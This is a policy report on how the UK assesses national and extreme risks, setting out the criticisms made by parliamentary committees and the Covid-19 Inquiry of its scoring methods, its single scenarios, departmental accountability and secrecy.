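# Parliamentary and Covid-19 Inquiry criticism of how the UK assesses national and extreme risks

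## How the UK assesses national risks, and who has examined the system

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious threats and hazards facing the country and its interests overseas. The government calls a risk a threat if it involves malicious intent, as in a terrorist attack, and a hazard if it does not, as in a flood or a pandemic that starts naturally. It also publishes a shorter version of the assessment, the National Risk Register (NRR). Ministries, emergency services and local councils use the two documents to decide what to prepare for, so an error in the assessment can leave them without the plans or supplies they need years later. Between 2020 and 2024, two parliamentary committees and a public inquiry examined this system, and all three found serious faults.

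The Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, has published the register since 2008. Its emergencies unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, kept two classified assessments until it merged them in 2019. One covered domestic emergencies over five years and the other covered wider national security over twenty, according to *Module 1 report* by Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024). The merged assessment contained about 130 risks and was current when Covid-19 arrived.

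### How a risk entered the assessment

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) contains a step-by-step account of the process, some of it from private correspondence with the Cabinet Office. The Secretariat ran the exercise every two years, in this order:

1. Each government department scanned its own policy area for dangers. The environment ministry looked for environmental risks, for example.
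2. For each risk it found, the department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", after consulting experts, its own chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry.
3. The Secretariat analysed the scenario and put it to independent expert groups, which the Secretariat itself convened, for challenge.
4. The department took the scenario back and filled in a template: a likelihood score, an impact score, what responding and recovering would require, and how uncertain all of this was.
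5. The department's chief scientific adviser reviewed the template.
6. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (the senior scientist in government) and committees of officials and ministers reviewed the whole collection and signed it off.

The department's officials identified, described and scored the risk, and the same department then had to prepare for it.

The scores depend on the reasonable worst-case scenario, because officials score one particular flood, for example, rather than flooding in general. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) summarises the current scenario for river flooding, a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Such a scenario is a planning tool rather than a forecast, and lies somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The House of Lords committee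 pointed out that deciding exactly where it lies is a subjective judgement.

Planners can work from a single flood scenario because preparations for a well-chosen one should also serve for similar floods. According to Hallett, a scenario had to pass a threshold of likelihood to get onto the list, and it also had to be informative and representative of the consequences that planners would face. The second condition is important because the plans may not fit an emergency that does not resemble the chosen scenario.

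### The scores

Likelihood and impact each had a score from 1 to 5. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so a score of 5 meant ten thousand times the likelihood or impact of a score of 1. The two scores together determined each risk's place on a grid called the likelihood-impact matrix.

Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by impact. Because each point on these scales is a tenfold step, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A risk at likelihood 2 and impact 5 therefore carries about the same expected harm as a risk at likelihood 5 and impact 2. A government might reasonably want to treat the first, a rare catastrophe, very differently from the second, a frequent nuisance, which is one reason to keep the two scores separate on a grid. An error of one point in either score is a tenfold error in the underlying quantity.

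The likelihood score stood for the chance of the scenario happening within the next two years. Officials estimated it from historical records and numerical models where they had them, and from qualitative evidence too. For impact they looked at seven dimensions:

- human welfare
- economic damage
- disruption to essential services
- environmental damage
- effects on behaviour
- security
- international relations

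When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, a briefing note put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% in any given year and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. Hallett reports that the 3% came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century. If each year is independent of the last, a 3% annual chance becomes about 6% over two years and 14% over five. Lengthening the window from two years to five therefore more than doubles the figure, even with no new evidence about influenza. The estimate also rests on only three events, though for most catastrophes there are even fewer.

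### Who was responsible

Each risk in the NSRA had a lead government department responsible for preparing for it. The Department for Transport leads on rail accidents, the environment ministry on floods, and the Department of Health and Social Care on pandemics. The Secretary of State, the department's most senior minister, had to produce plans to prevent the risk, reduce its impact or respond to it. Other departments and the Cabinet Office had a supporting role.

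The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could help departments but not give them orders. Katharine Hammond, who directed it from 2016 to 2020, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it was principally a "co-ordinating" body. It led the risk assessment, advised the Prime Minister on emergencies and ran COBR, the Cabinet committee that takes quick decisions in a crisis. But it had no power to formally audit a department's preparedness or to interrogate its plans. Secretaries of State answered for those plans to the Cabinet Office and, the House of Lords committee wrote, "arguably" to the Prime Minister.

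Local resilience forums bring together the police, fire and ambulance services, councils, the NHS and bodies such as the Environment Agency. The NSRA had two versions, one classified Secret and the other Official-Sensitive. The forums received paper copies of the Official-Sensitive version and used them to write local risk assessments and plans. Everyone else had the NRR, in which the government outlined the main risks and its measures against them, and gave advice to households and businesses.

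### The system in 2026

The COBR Directorate in the Cabinet Office has taken over this work from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The government formed the directorate in 2025 by merging its units for long-term resilience and crisis response. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) shows that much of the earlier procedure remains. Departments own and score the risks, each risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario, and panels of technical and scientific experts review the results. Each panel now has an independent chairperson. The lead government department rule also still applies.

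The UK government's latest register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Its scoring differs from the 2019 rules in two ways. Officials now assess hazards over five years but still assess malicious threats over two, on the ground that those change faster. The boundaries between likelihood bands also now rise fivefold instead of tenfold (below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%). The old influenza estimate of 14% over five years would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood on this scale. The 2026 entry for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen also scores 4 for likelihood, and the maximum 5 for impact.

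### The three critics

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy is a standing committee of both Houses of Parliament that considers the government's National Security Strategy. It can require documents and examine witnesses. Its predecessor opened an inquiry into biosecurity in July 2019, but the December general election ended it. The new committee, chaired by the Labour MP Margaret Beckett, returned to the subject, using the pandemic as a test case. It received 31 written submissions, heard ten witnesses and had a private briefing from the Cabinet Office on the NSRA.

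The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published *Biosecurity and national security* on 18 December 2020, the same day the government released a new NRR. The government had ranked an influenza pandemic in its highest tier of security risks since 2010, and an international index in 2019 had placed the UK second of 195 countries for health security. The committee nevertheless found "profound shortcomings" in national security oversight and governance. It did not accept that the novelty of the virus fully explained the government's difficulties, and blamed long-standing gaps in planning. This was the narrowest of the three investigations because it dealt with biological risks to human health. Its conclusions about the wider system are extrapolated from that one case, although the case was a very large one.

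The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in October 2020 with a much wider remit, covering "disruptive national hazards". Under Lord Arbuthnot, it heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions, on subjects from artificial intelligence to the nuclear industry. Its members also read the Official-Sensitive NSRA. They could not discuss the contents in public, so they used the document to check their conclusions and raised possible amendments with ministers privately. Having read the NSRA gives their criticism of it unusual authority, but outside readers cannot repeat this check.

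The committee reported on 3 December 2021 and concluded that the NSRA is "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* web page confirms that the committee then closed. This is normal for a temporary committee, but it left nobody with the specific job of asking, a year or two later, what the government had done about the report.

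The same committee found no single accepted definition of an extreme risk and adopted its own, which covers high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. These events can be global, national or regional, and the harm may be loss of life, loss of value or other serious damage to society. The committee included slow-building, chronic dangers such as antimicrobial resistance as well as sudden shocks. Under its definition, a risk is extreme because of its potential impact, however unlikely it is. The NSRA, by contrast, included risks based on their likelihood of occurring within two years, and much of the committee's criticism of the method stems from that difference.

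The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is a statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005. It is independent of Parliament, and its chair can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, announced it in May 2021 and appointed Baroness Hallett, a former judge, as chair that December. She divided the work into modules, beginning with how prepared the country was before the pandemic. For this first module, her team obtained more than 200 witness statements, disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the participants and called 68 witnesses.

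Hallett published the Module 1 report on 18 July 2024. She concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that the planning of its governments and civil services had "failed their citizens". Much of her argument concerns whole-system civil emergencies, her term for those that affect most of society and need every level of government at once, unlike a rail crash, where the transport ministry can lead. She made ten recommendations and wanted the government to carry them out together. They included planning for a wider range of scenarios, ending the lead government department model for whole-system emergencies, and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

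The three bodies' criticisms are not fully independent of one another. All three bodies had the benefit of hindsight about the pandemic, and they heard some of the same witnesses. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser through most of the pandemic, gave evidence to all of them. Early in 2021 the Secretariat also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the NSRA. That review supports the criticisms, since it too recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. Hallett records that officials drew on parts of it for the 2022 edition.

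None of the three critics can bind the government. A parliamentary committee can question ministers and publish recommendations, but the government can reject them. A statutory inquiry can force a minister to give evidence but cannot force a reform, and Hallett accepted that how much to spend on preparing for emergencies is a decision for elected politicians alone. Another temporary committee, the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee, has since judged in *Are we ready?* (16 November 2026) that the UK is underprepared and that the government appears complacent.

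## Criticism of the method: likelihood, time horizon and single scenarios

In the 2017 NRR, officials estimated that pandemic influenza could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK. For an emerging infectious disease, a category that included new coronaviruses, they expected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, after three lockdowns, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19, according to the House of Lords committee. That is more than 1,600 times the upper estimate for an emerging infectious disease. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the committee's report in January 2023, the opening speaker put the deaths at 211,000.

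The defence is that nobody should judge a planning scenario as a forecast. The Covid-19 toll also falls well inside the range for influenza, so planners had a scenario of roughly the right size, but for a different disease. Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the committee that the UK had been "very well prepared for pandemic flu" and that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza.

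This answers the complaint that officials failed to predict Covid-19, but it answers less well the complaint that they failed to prepare, because the scenario sets the scale of preparations. A health service that expects a few thousand cases of a new disease has little reason to build the capacity to test millions of people. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, told the committee that the failure to expand testing capacity had ended community testing in March 2020.

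In the 2017 figures, officials gave both diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood over a five-year period. Their error was in assessing impact, so neither the likelihood score nor a short time horizon can explain the estimate of 100 deaths. The critics need other evidence for their objections to those two parts of the method.

### Estimating likelihood

Much of that evidence concerns risks with no statistical record, especially deliberate attacks. The House of Lords committee thought officials could often estimate the impact of a scenario reasonably well, but that estimates of its likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

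Suppose experts agree only that an attack has a 0.3% to 3% chance of happening. On the 2019 scale, where each point was a tenfold step, that uncertainty is as wide as a whole row of the likelihood-impact matrix, which a single point on the grid cannot show. The narrower bands of 2026 make the problem slightly worse. A range of 0.3% to 3% still covers one step, from a score of 2 to 3, but a range of 0.8% to 8% covers two, from 2 to 4.

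Sir Patrick Vallance warned decision-makers against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from its position on the matrix. He added that officials calculate likelihood differently for malicious and non-malicious risks, which could skew planning and funding. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, worried that people focus on likelihood and neglect rare events whose impact is too large to ignore. The committee concluded that the matrix "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence".

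The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) listed the use of a single, consistent method for every risk among the NSRA's strengths. This argument has some merit, because a government with a limited budget has to rank its risks, and without any estimate of likelihood it would have to treat an asteroid strike like a flood. However, the committee wanted to add a second matrix, plotting impact against vulnerability, rather than remove the existing one.

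Witnesses had suggested several versions of this idea. Kristen MacAskill proposed comparing the possible impact of an event with how well the system could respond. Jim Hall, a professor who studies infrastructure risk, and his colleagues wanted officials to look for the points in infrastructure networks where a failure would cause the most disruption. Officials could check either of these, for example by counting their own stockpiles, more easily than they could estimate the likelihood of an attack, which requires guessing an enemy's intentions.

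The government has moved slowly on this. In 2022 it agreed only to consider the value of focusing more on vulnerability. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which ministers described as "semi-independent", had recommended piloting an assessment that considers preparedness instead of likelihood. In its *Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report*, the UK Government (2025) promised to run that pilot by 2026. The July 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact.

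### The time horizon and the velocity of a risk

The 2019 assessment looked only two years ahead. Hargreaves defended the short horizon, arguing that officials can describe a risk with more nuance over a short period and are less certain of its direction over a long one. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

When risks have a steady annual chance, the time horizon makes little difference to their ranking, because going from two years to five multiplies every small probability by about 2.5. But the horizon affects which risks clear the threshold for inclusion and how serious they look. The influenza estimate of about 6% over two years becomes 37% over fifteen. A slow-building danger such as antimicrobial resistance may never look urgent if officials only look two years ahead.

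Some risks change too fast for an assessment that officials redo every two years. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, called the speed at which a risk can go from unlikely to likely its "velocity", and told the House of Lords committee that ignoring it was a "significant blind spot". For example, if the chance of an event doubled every six months, it would grow sixteenfold between one assessment and the next, which is more than a full point on the 2019 scale. More frequent updates would solve this problem, but a longer time horizon would not.

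The committee therefore asked for several changes at once:

- a five-year horizon for the NSRA as a whole
- a fresh assessment of every risk each year
- more frequent reviews of risks with a high velocity
- an additional 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks

Some witnesses wanted a "live" document that officials would update continuously. Gideon Henderson, the environment ministry's chief scientific adviser, agreed that officials should watch risks continuously but thought a regular deadline was still useful because it forces people to act.

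The government accepted about half of this criticism. In 2022 the Cabinet Office agreed to assess risks over periods of up to five years where appropriate and to move to a live process. It kept a two-year period for malicious risks, saying that the uncertainty became "unacceptably high" beyond that. By 2025 officials were updating the assessment several times a year. Both time limits still apply in 2026.

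Because of the split in time horizons, risks with the same likelihood score can have different annual chances. A flood with a 4% chance over five years and an attack with a 4% chance over two would both score 3, but the attack's annual chance would be about 2%, against 0.8% for the flood. The UK government nevertheless presents the common scales in its 2026 guide as a way to compare different threats accurately.

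In its 2022 response, the government did not commit to a 15-year assessment. It instead set up a separate process for chronic risks and published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, with another edition due before the end of this Parliament. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as climate change make sudden emergencies worse. This meets part of the committee's request, but the committee also wanted a longer view of rare, sudden events such as a severe solar storm, which is unlikely in any given five years.

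### One scenario for each risk

Three current or former Government Chief Scientific Advisers told the House of Lords committee that a risk might need more than one scenario. One of them, Sir John Beddington, described "enormous variation" between the very worst case, the reasonable worst case and the most probable case. The committee recommended using several scenarios for any risk that could unfold in several ways.

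Covid-19 is usually the main example given for assessing a risk with more than one scenario, and it does support that argument. But the 2017 register already had two entries for outbreaks of human disease. One assumed a very large outbreak of influenza, and the other assumed a very small outbreak of a new disease. Neither covered a large outbreak of a new disease. More scenarios would have helped only if one of them had covered this, so the range of scenarios matters more than their number.

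In its 2022 response, the Cabinet Office agreed to add scenarios where they would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response would differ. That December, the UK Government (2022) reported in its *Resilience Framework* that it had updated the NSRA using the new method, with multiple scenarios. The 2025 response went a little further. Cabinet Office guidance now requires departments to generate varied scenarios when assessing a risk, and the government promised to make these more prominent in the NSRA.

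The UK Government would not give up the single benchmark, though. It argued that a "plausible yet challenging" worst case is the right standard for building general capabilities that can be used in many emergencies. This has a practical basis, because a stockpile has to be some definite size. But such a benchmark determines only how much to prepare, and influenza and a coronavirus may need different kinds of preparation.

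As a result, the 2026 register has separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water floods, and its pandemic entry now covers unknown pathogens, which closes the particular gap that Covid-19 exposed. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, although the UK government acknowledges in its guide that the real share could be higher or lower. According to the Cabinet Office, officials have also widened their pandemic planning from influenza to all five routes by which a disease can spread, including contact and insects. But each risk still has its reasonable worst-case scenario, as does each health hazard in the UK Health Security Agency's more detailed *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025).

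### Averaging the impact scores

Beddington also objected to how officials calculated the impact score. He told the House of Lords committee that they averaged the scores for the different dimensions of harm, and that the result was not meaningful. He wanted the government to publish the different kinds of impact separately.

For example, a risk that scores 5 on one of the seven dimensions and 1 on the other six averages 11/7, or about 1.6, so a catastrophe of one particular kind appears near the bottom of the scale.

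The tenfold steps cause much of this. If a score of 1 stands for one unit of harm, a score of 5 stands for 10,000 units. The average harm across the seven dimensions is about 1,430 units, which corresponds to a score of about 4.2. This assumes, as any single score must, that a unit of economic damage is comparable with a unit of environmental damage. The same risk therefore scores 1.6 or 4.2, depending on whether officials average the scores or the harms they represent.

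The detail did exist inside government. According to a Cabinet Office account released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments enter specific information for each dimension, using the same criteria for every scenario. Someone looking only at the matrix could not find the 5, which was recorded in the full template.

The committee did not turn Beddington's point into a recommendation, so the government never had to reply to it directly. The rule seems to have changed anyway. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the impact score is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. That phrase is not a formula, but such a rule would put the risk in the illustration at or near 5.

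### Risks that cause other risks

The NSRA mostly treated each risk on its own. Hall told the House of Lords committee about tests of the electricity system in which 40% of the failures led to failures in other infrastructure. The researchers chose which failures to test, so this figure does not measure the chance that a given power cut will spread, but it suggests that assessing a power cut alone will often leave out much of the damage. In related work, Hall's team found that 15% of homes in the country were at risk of flooding, but that 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk.

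The committee asked for several cascading scenarios, informed by computer models of how infrastructure networks depend on one another. It recognised that this was difficult. Ian Lisk of the Met Office said no country had solved the problem.

The government has changed a good deal in this area. In 2023 it added an analysis of linked risks to the NSRA, covering risks that make another more likely and risks that would do much more damage if they happened together. It has also built a digital version of the NSRA in which ministers and senior officials can combine several risks and see which impacts grow. The 2026 register also raises the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than expected.

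The register still has only eight linked scenarios, while its 87 standalone risks can form 3,741 different pairs. Nobody could write a useful scenario for every pair, let alone for longer chains. This is a good reason to plan for consequences as well as causes.

### Planning for consequences, and Renn's classes

The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, a specialist in communicating risk, pointed out that very different disasters often have similar knock-on effects. A storm, a cyber attack or an equipment fault can each leave a hospital without power and in need of a generator. The House of Lords committee wanted officials to organise the whole assessment around these shared consequences, with a short additional list of risks that are exceptionally severe or need specialised plans.

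The Cabinet Office replied that it already worked this way. Its National Resilience Planning Assumptions bring together the consequences that the risks share, with the largest plausible scale and duration of each, so that departments can build general capabilities. The committee knew of these assumptions and wanted them at the centre of the assessment, but in 2026 the register is still a list of risks.

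For the risks themselves, the committee recommended the classes devised by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher. Renn argued that likelihood and impact are not enough to show how a government should manage a risk. He added other criteria, such as how uncertain the estimates are, whether the damage is reversible and how long it takes to appear, and used them to form six classes with names from Greek mythology:

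- **Damocles** risks have a high impact and a low probability, as with a nuclear accident.
- **Cyclops** risks also have a high impact, but their likelihood is very uncertain. Earthquakes are an example.
- **Cassandra** risks are both likely and severe, but the harm comes long after the cause, so the public worries too little. Climate change belongs here.

The NSRA grouped risks by theme, so two risks in the same group could need different responses. Renn's classes would separate such risks, and Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of his system. The Cabinet Office promised in 2022 to give the classes "due consideration", but the 2026 guide divides risks into only two types, acute and chronic. This division partly reflects the Cassandra class but does not separate Damocles risks from Cyclops risks.

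### Hallett's recommendation compared

Hallett reached many of the same conclusions from the single case of the pandemic. She recommended that the governments of the UK and its nations stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, and she listed what a new approach should do:

- assess a wider range of scenarios
- consider how to prevent and mitigate an emergency, as well as how to deal with its consequences
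- analyse how risks combine
- assess long-term risks and how they interact with short-term ones
- assess the effect of each risk on vulnerable people
- take account of the UK's capacity and capabilities

Each item corresponds to a fault she saw in the old method. The two bodies agree about scenarios, combined risks and the long term. The last item also resembles the committee's idea of vulnerability, since both would have officials compare the danger with the country's ability to cope.

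The committee wanted planners to focus more on the outcome of an emergency than on the specific risk, while Hallett wanted them to consider prevention as well as consequences. Prevention depends on the cause. A hospital can prepare for a surge of patients without knowing which disease they will have, but stopping a disease from spreading requires knowing how it spreads. The difference is partly one of emphasis, as the committee also wanted the NSRA to include mitigation. Hallett's approach seems the safer guide for pandemics, because early action can prevent the worst consequences.

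She also gave more weight to people especially at risk. The UK Government replied that it had issued new guidance to departments in October 2024 and that the NSRA already had an impact category for vulnerable people. On prevention, the Government promised to state the assumptions behind each assessment more explicitly during 2025.

### Whether the remedies make the assessment worse

Longer horizons and extra scenarios could make the NSRA vaguer and harder to use. The House of Lords committee found the NSRA "too long to be a useful document", yet asked for many additions. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, had already complained that the 38 risks in the 2020 register were not much of a guide to where money should go. The 2026 edition lists 87 risks, plus the linked scenarios. The register grew partly because the Cabinet Office declassified far more of the NSRA for the 2023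 edition.

The worry about vagueness is the weaker part of this objection, because using a single scenario does not remove uncertainty. In 2017 a new disease could already have killed far more than 100 people, whether or not anyone had recorded that possibility. A short time horizon does not remove uncertainty either when preparations take longer than two years.

Length is a more serious problem. Three scenarios for every risk in the 2026 register would mean writing, scoring and reviewing 261. The committee proposed listing only the gravest risks individually, covering the rest by the consequences they share, and replacing the long PDF with a website. The government has kept the full list and added the digital platform for officials and a short guide for new readers.

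The 2022 rule allows extra scenarios only where the response would differ. This sensibly limits the number of scenarios, but it works only if somebody recognises the difference in advance. Millett told the committee that before Covid-19, senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease killing millions.

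## Criticism of responsibility, secrecy and independent challenge

Officials had placed a pandemic in the top tier of national security risks for ten years before Covid-19, so the assessment was right in this respect. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy concluded in 2020 that, despite this ranking, there had been too few exercises and too little practical work to reduce the danger. If so, a better assessment would not have been enough, because nobody was making departments act on the existing one.

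### Leadership on biological security

The committee found a "striking absence of strategic leadership" on biological security. Thirteen departments and agencies and the devolved administrations were due to sit on a board to coordinate the government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy. By late 2020 the board had met only twice, though a working group below it had met about 12 times. Sir Patrick Vallance formally had direct oversight of the strategy's results, but he told the committee that in practice he reviewed and commented on an annual progress report. Major General Jonathan Shaw, who had experience of COBR, compared central government to a "polo mint", with a hole in the middle.

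Public health also seems to have received less attention than other top-tier risks. Only two of the 89 commitments in the 2015 defence and security review concerned it, compared with 12 for cyber threats. Lord Sedwill, then National Security Adviser, said government tends to organise itself around threats such as terrorism, even though natural hazards can do more harm. House of Commons analysts tried to compare spending on threats and hazards but could not reach a firm conclusion, so the evidence of neglect comes from testimony and lists of commitments rather than budgets.

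The committee's main recommendations were:

- a Cabinet Office task force to lead on biological security and audit whether departments had built the emergency capabilities they had planned
- an annual ministerial report to Parliament on preparedness for top-tier risks, including stockpiles and spare capacity in public services
- protected funding for preparedness over several years
- a table-top exercise at least once a year and a large cross-government exercise at least every three years, with a fixed timetable for publishing the results
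- a national centre for biosecurity

In its February 2021 reply, published by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, the government did not commit to any of these proposals. It answered the call for a task force by restating that each risk had a lead government department, and the call for an annual report by listing documents it already published. It did announce a National Situation Centre to bring together data on crises, a programme to review readiness for the most serious risks, and several reviews of how it governed resilience.

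The government also argued that it was unwise to settle a new biosecurity strategy before learning the lessons of a pandemic that was still going on. Although this was a reasonable argument for delaying the strategy, it was a weak one for declining to tell Parliament each year what was in the stockpiles.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, led a three-day exercise called Cygnus, in which more than 950 people rehearsed the peak of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus affected half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Cygnus was a command post exercise, in which staff practise decisions and communication without moving real patients or supplies.

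The organisers concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Services could not always move extra people and supplies to where they were needed, and local areas needed more help to plan for excess deaths and pressure on social care. Organisations were also relying on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that knowledge was disappearing. The simulated death toll was at most about half of the 750,000 in the reasonable worst-case scenario, so the plans fell short even in a milder emergency than the one officials were meant to prepare for.

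The national influenza plan had five stages: detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. Exercise Cygnus covered only treatment and escalation. According to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, no large exercise since at least 2010 had covered the other three stages. Cygnus also did not include a rehearsal of handing out protective equipment, and it apparently did not test contact tracing or the capacity to test large numbers of people.

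Witnesses gave practical reasons for limiting what the exercise covered. John Simpson of Public Health England, who had been directly involved, said that organisers could not take people out of their jobs for a month. Exercises on this scale usually take at least a year to plan, and Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, spoke of the "enormous efforts" they require. These are good reasons for leaving things out of a single exercise, but they do not explain why there was only one national exercise of this kind in a decade, when several could have covered all five stages between them.

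The government said it had used the lessons from Cygnus to draft emergency legislation, set up an advisory group on ethics, improve plans for expanding health and social care, and write a new standard for local resilience forums. Clara Swinson, a senior health official, believed that the country was "undoubtedly in a better position" as a result. But the government did not mention Cygnus in the Biological Security Strategy it published two years after the exercise, and ministers who had taken part may not have seen the findings because they had changed jobs. The report did not become public until 2020, after a leak to the press.

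Exercises other than Cygnus also gave warnings. Earlier in 2016, Public Health England had run a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. The Scottish Government rehearsed a MERS outbreak in a one-day exercise, Iris, in 2018 and identified possible problems with protective equipment and community testing. Officials had therefore thought about coronaviruses before 2020. But MERS spreads much less easily between people than Covid-19, so these exercises alone would not have prepared anyone for a nationwide epidemic.

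### Departments that checked their own plans

Mordaunt told the committee that one lesson of Covid-19 was not to let departments "mark their own homework". Roger Hargreaves rejected the idea that nobody scrutinised them, saying that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat would "push and prod departments all the time". Both accounts can be true, because the Secretariat could press a department to fix a gap that Cygnus had exposed but had no power to stop it from spending its money on something else.

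Departments often have reasons to make that choice. Sedwill said that each Secretary of State has to balance the department's ordinary work against the national risks it owns. Between 2015–16 and 2018–19, the health department's total spending rose by 4% after inflation, while its public health grants to councils fell by 13%. These grants paid for much more than emergency planning, so the figures do not measure preparedness, but they show how hospitals can take priority over long-term work within the same budget. An auditor could not have supplied the missing money, but it could have shown the Cabinet and Parliament the choice being made.

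The committee accepted that the lead department model can make one minister clearly answerable and encourage a department to take emergency planning seriously. But in a pandemic, much of the damage falls on schools, businesses and courts, which the health department does not run. Hallett found that the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, gave too little attention to the economic and social consequences of the response.

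### Secrecy

The House of Lords committee described an "unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy" around risk management. It accepted that some secrecy was important but thought the government used it too readily, sometimes from fear of criticism. Local resilience forums, councils, volunteer groups and businesses struggled to get the information they needed to prepare.

In its 2021 reply, the government said it classified the results of exercises and details of its current capabilities so that attackers could not use them to find weaknesses. Hargreaves gave another reason, which was that people in an exercise are more honest about their failings if they do not expect to read about them in the newspapers.

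The argument that publishing information could help attackers is strong for something like a list of vulnerable electricity substations. It is weaker for natural hazards, which involve no attacker. But a hostile state considering a biological attack might want to know how slowly the UK can expand testing, so it would be too simple to keep all information about threats secret and publish everything about hazards.

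It is better to share sensitive information with a limited group than to withhold it from nearly everyone. The Joint Committee had offered to receive such material in confidence, as the House of Lords committee had already done with the NSRA. Council emergency planners could work under similar rules. Ministers eventually published the Cygnus report, which suggests that much of it had not needed to be kept secret for four years.

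The government has since declassified much more of the NSRA, but complaints about secrecy have continued. In 2025 the government completed an audit of the UK's relationship with China but withheld it, saying that publishing most of the detail would damage national security. Lord Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that withholding the audit made it harder for councils, universities and technology firms to coordinate their dealings with China. In its March 2026 report the committee asked the government to avoid being "unduly opaque".

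### The role of ministers

The National Security Council, a group of senior ministers chaired by the Prime Minister, discusses the government's security objectives. Its subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies was meant to oversee the biosecurity strategy and the programme for building general emergency capabilities. The subcommittee stopped operating in July 2019, when Boris Johnson took office, and had not resumed by the end of 2020.

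Hallett criticised how often ministers met and how they worked. She said they frequently had no training in civil emergencies, received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options from officials and advisers, and did not challenge the advice enough. She thought "groupthink" often weakened that advice. Mordaunt had also said that large exercises had become less common, leaving ministers fewer chances to rehearse for emergencies.

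The end of the subcommittee mattered less than it may seem. It existed for almost three years after Cygnus, but nobody held a large exercise in that time on the stages that Cygnus had left out. It ended only about six months before the new virus emerged. Ministers could not have done much at its meetings without an audit showing which departments had failed to act.

### An auditor, a red team or a stronger centre

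The House of Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It wanted independent pressure on departments, an annual audit, and planners who were accountable to Parliament as well as to colleagues in government.

For whole-system emergencies, Hallett recommended that the Cabinet Office take over from the lead department, monitor other departments' preparations and take unresolved problems to a single Cabinet-level committee chaired by the Prime Minister or their deputy. She also recommended an independent body, established by law, to assess the UK's preparedness and advise its four governments.

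She also wanted a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, the governments would have to publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevented it. Under these rules, the Cygnus findings would have appeared by January 2017 and the action plan by April 2017, almost three years before Covid-19.

Her other proposal was for red teams, groups of people from outside government who challenge the assumptions in a plan. An auditor checking the influenza plan in 2018 could have found that the lessons of Cygnus had not been fully implemented, but might still have accepted a plan that was complete but prepared for the wrong disease. A red team might have asked why everyone was so sure that the next pandemic would be influenza, though it would be less useful than an auditor for checking each year whether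 a department had done what it promised.

The main objection to an independent body is that ministers, whom voters can remove, should decide how much to spend on unlikely disasters. Hallett agreed with this principle. The objection would be serious if the body could order departments to buy equipment, but it is weaker if the body only inspects and reports. The usual model is the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that publishes its view of the government's progress on climate policy. Ministers have to reply but still choose the policy. A similar body for risk would give Parliament better evidence for holding ministers to account.

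Another committee could still make matters worse. It would add to the existing institutions, which Hallett called "labyrinthine", and it might recruit from the same small group of experts who had agreed about influenza. These risks are a reason to give it a narrow remit and to keep the red teams separate from it.

### What the government changed

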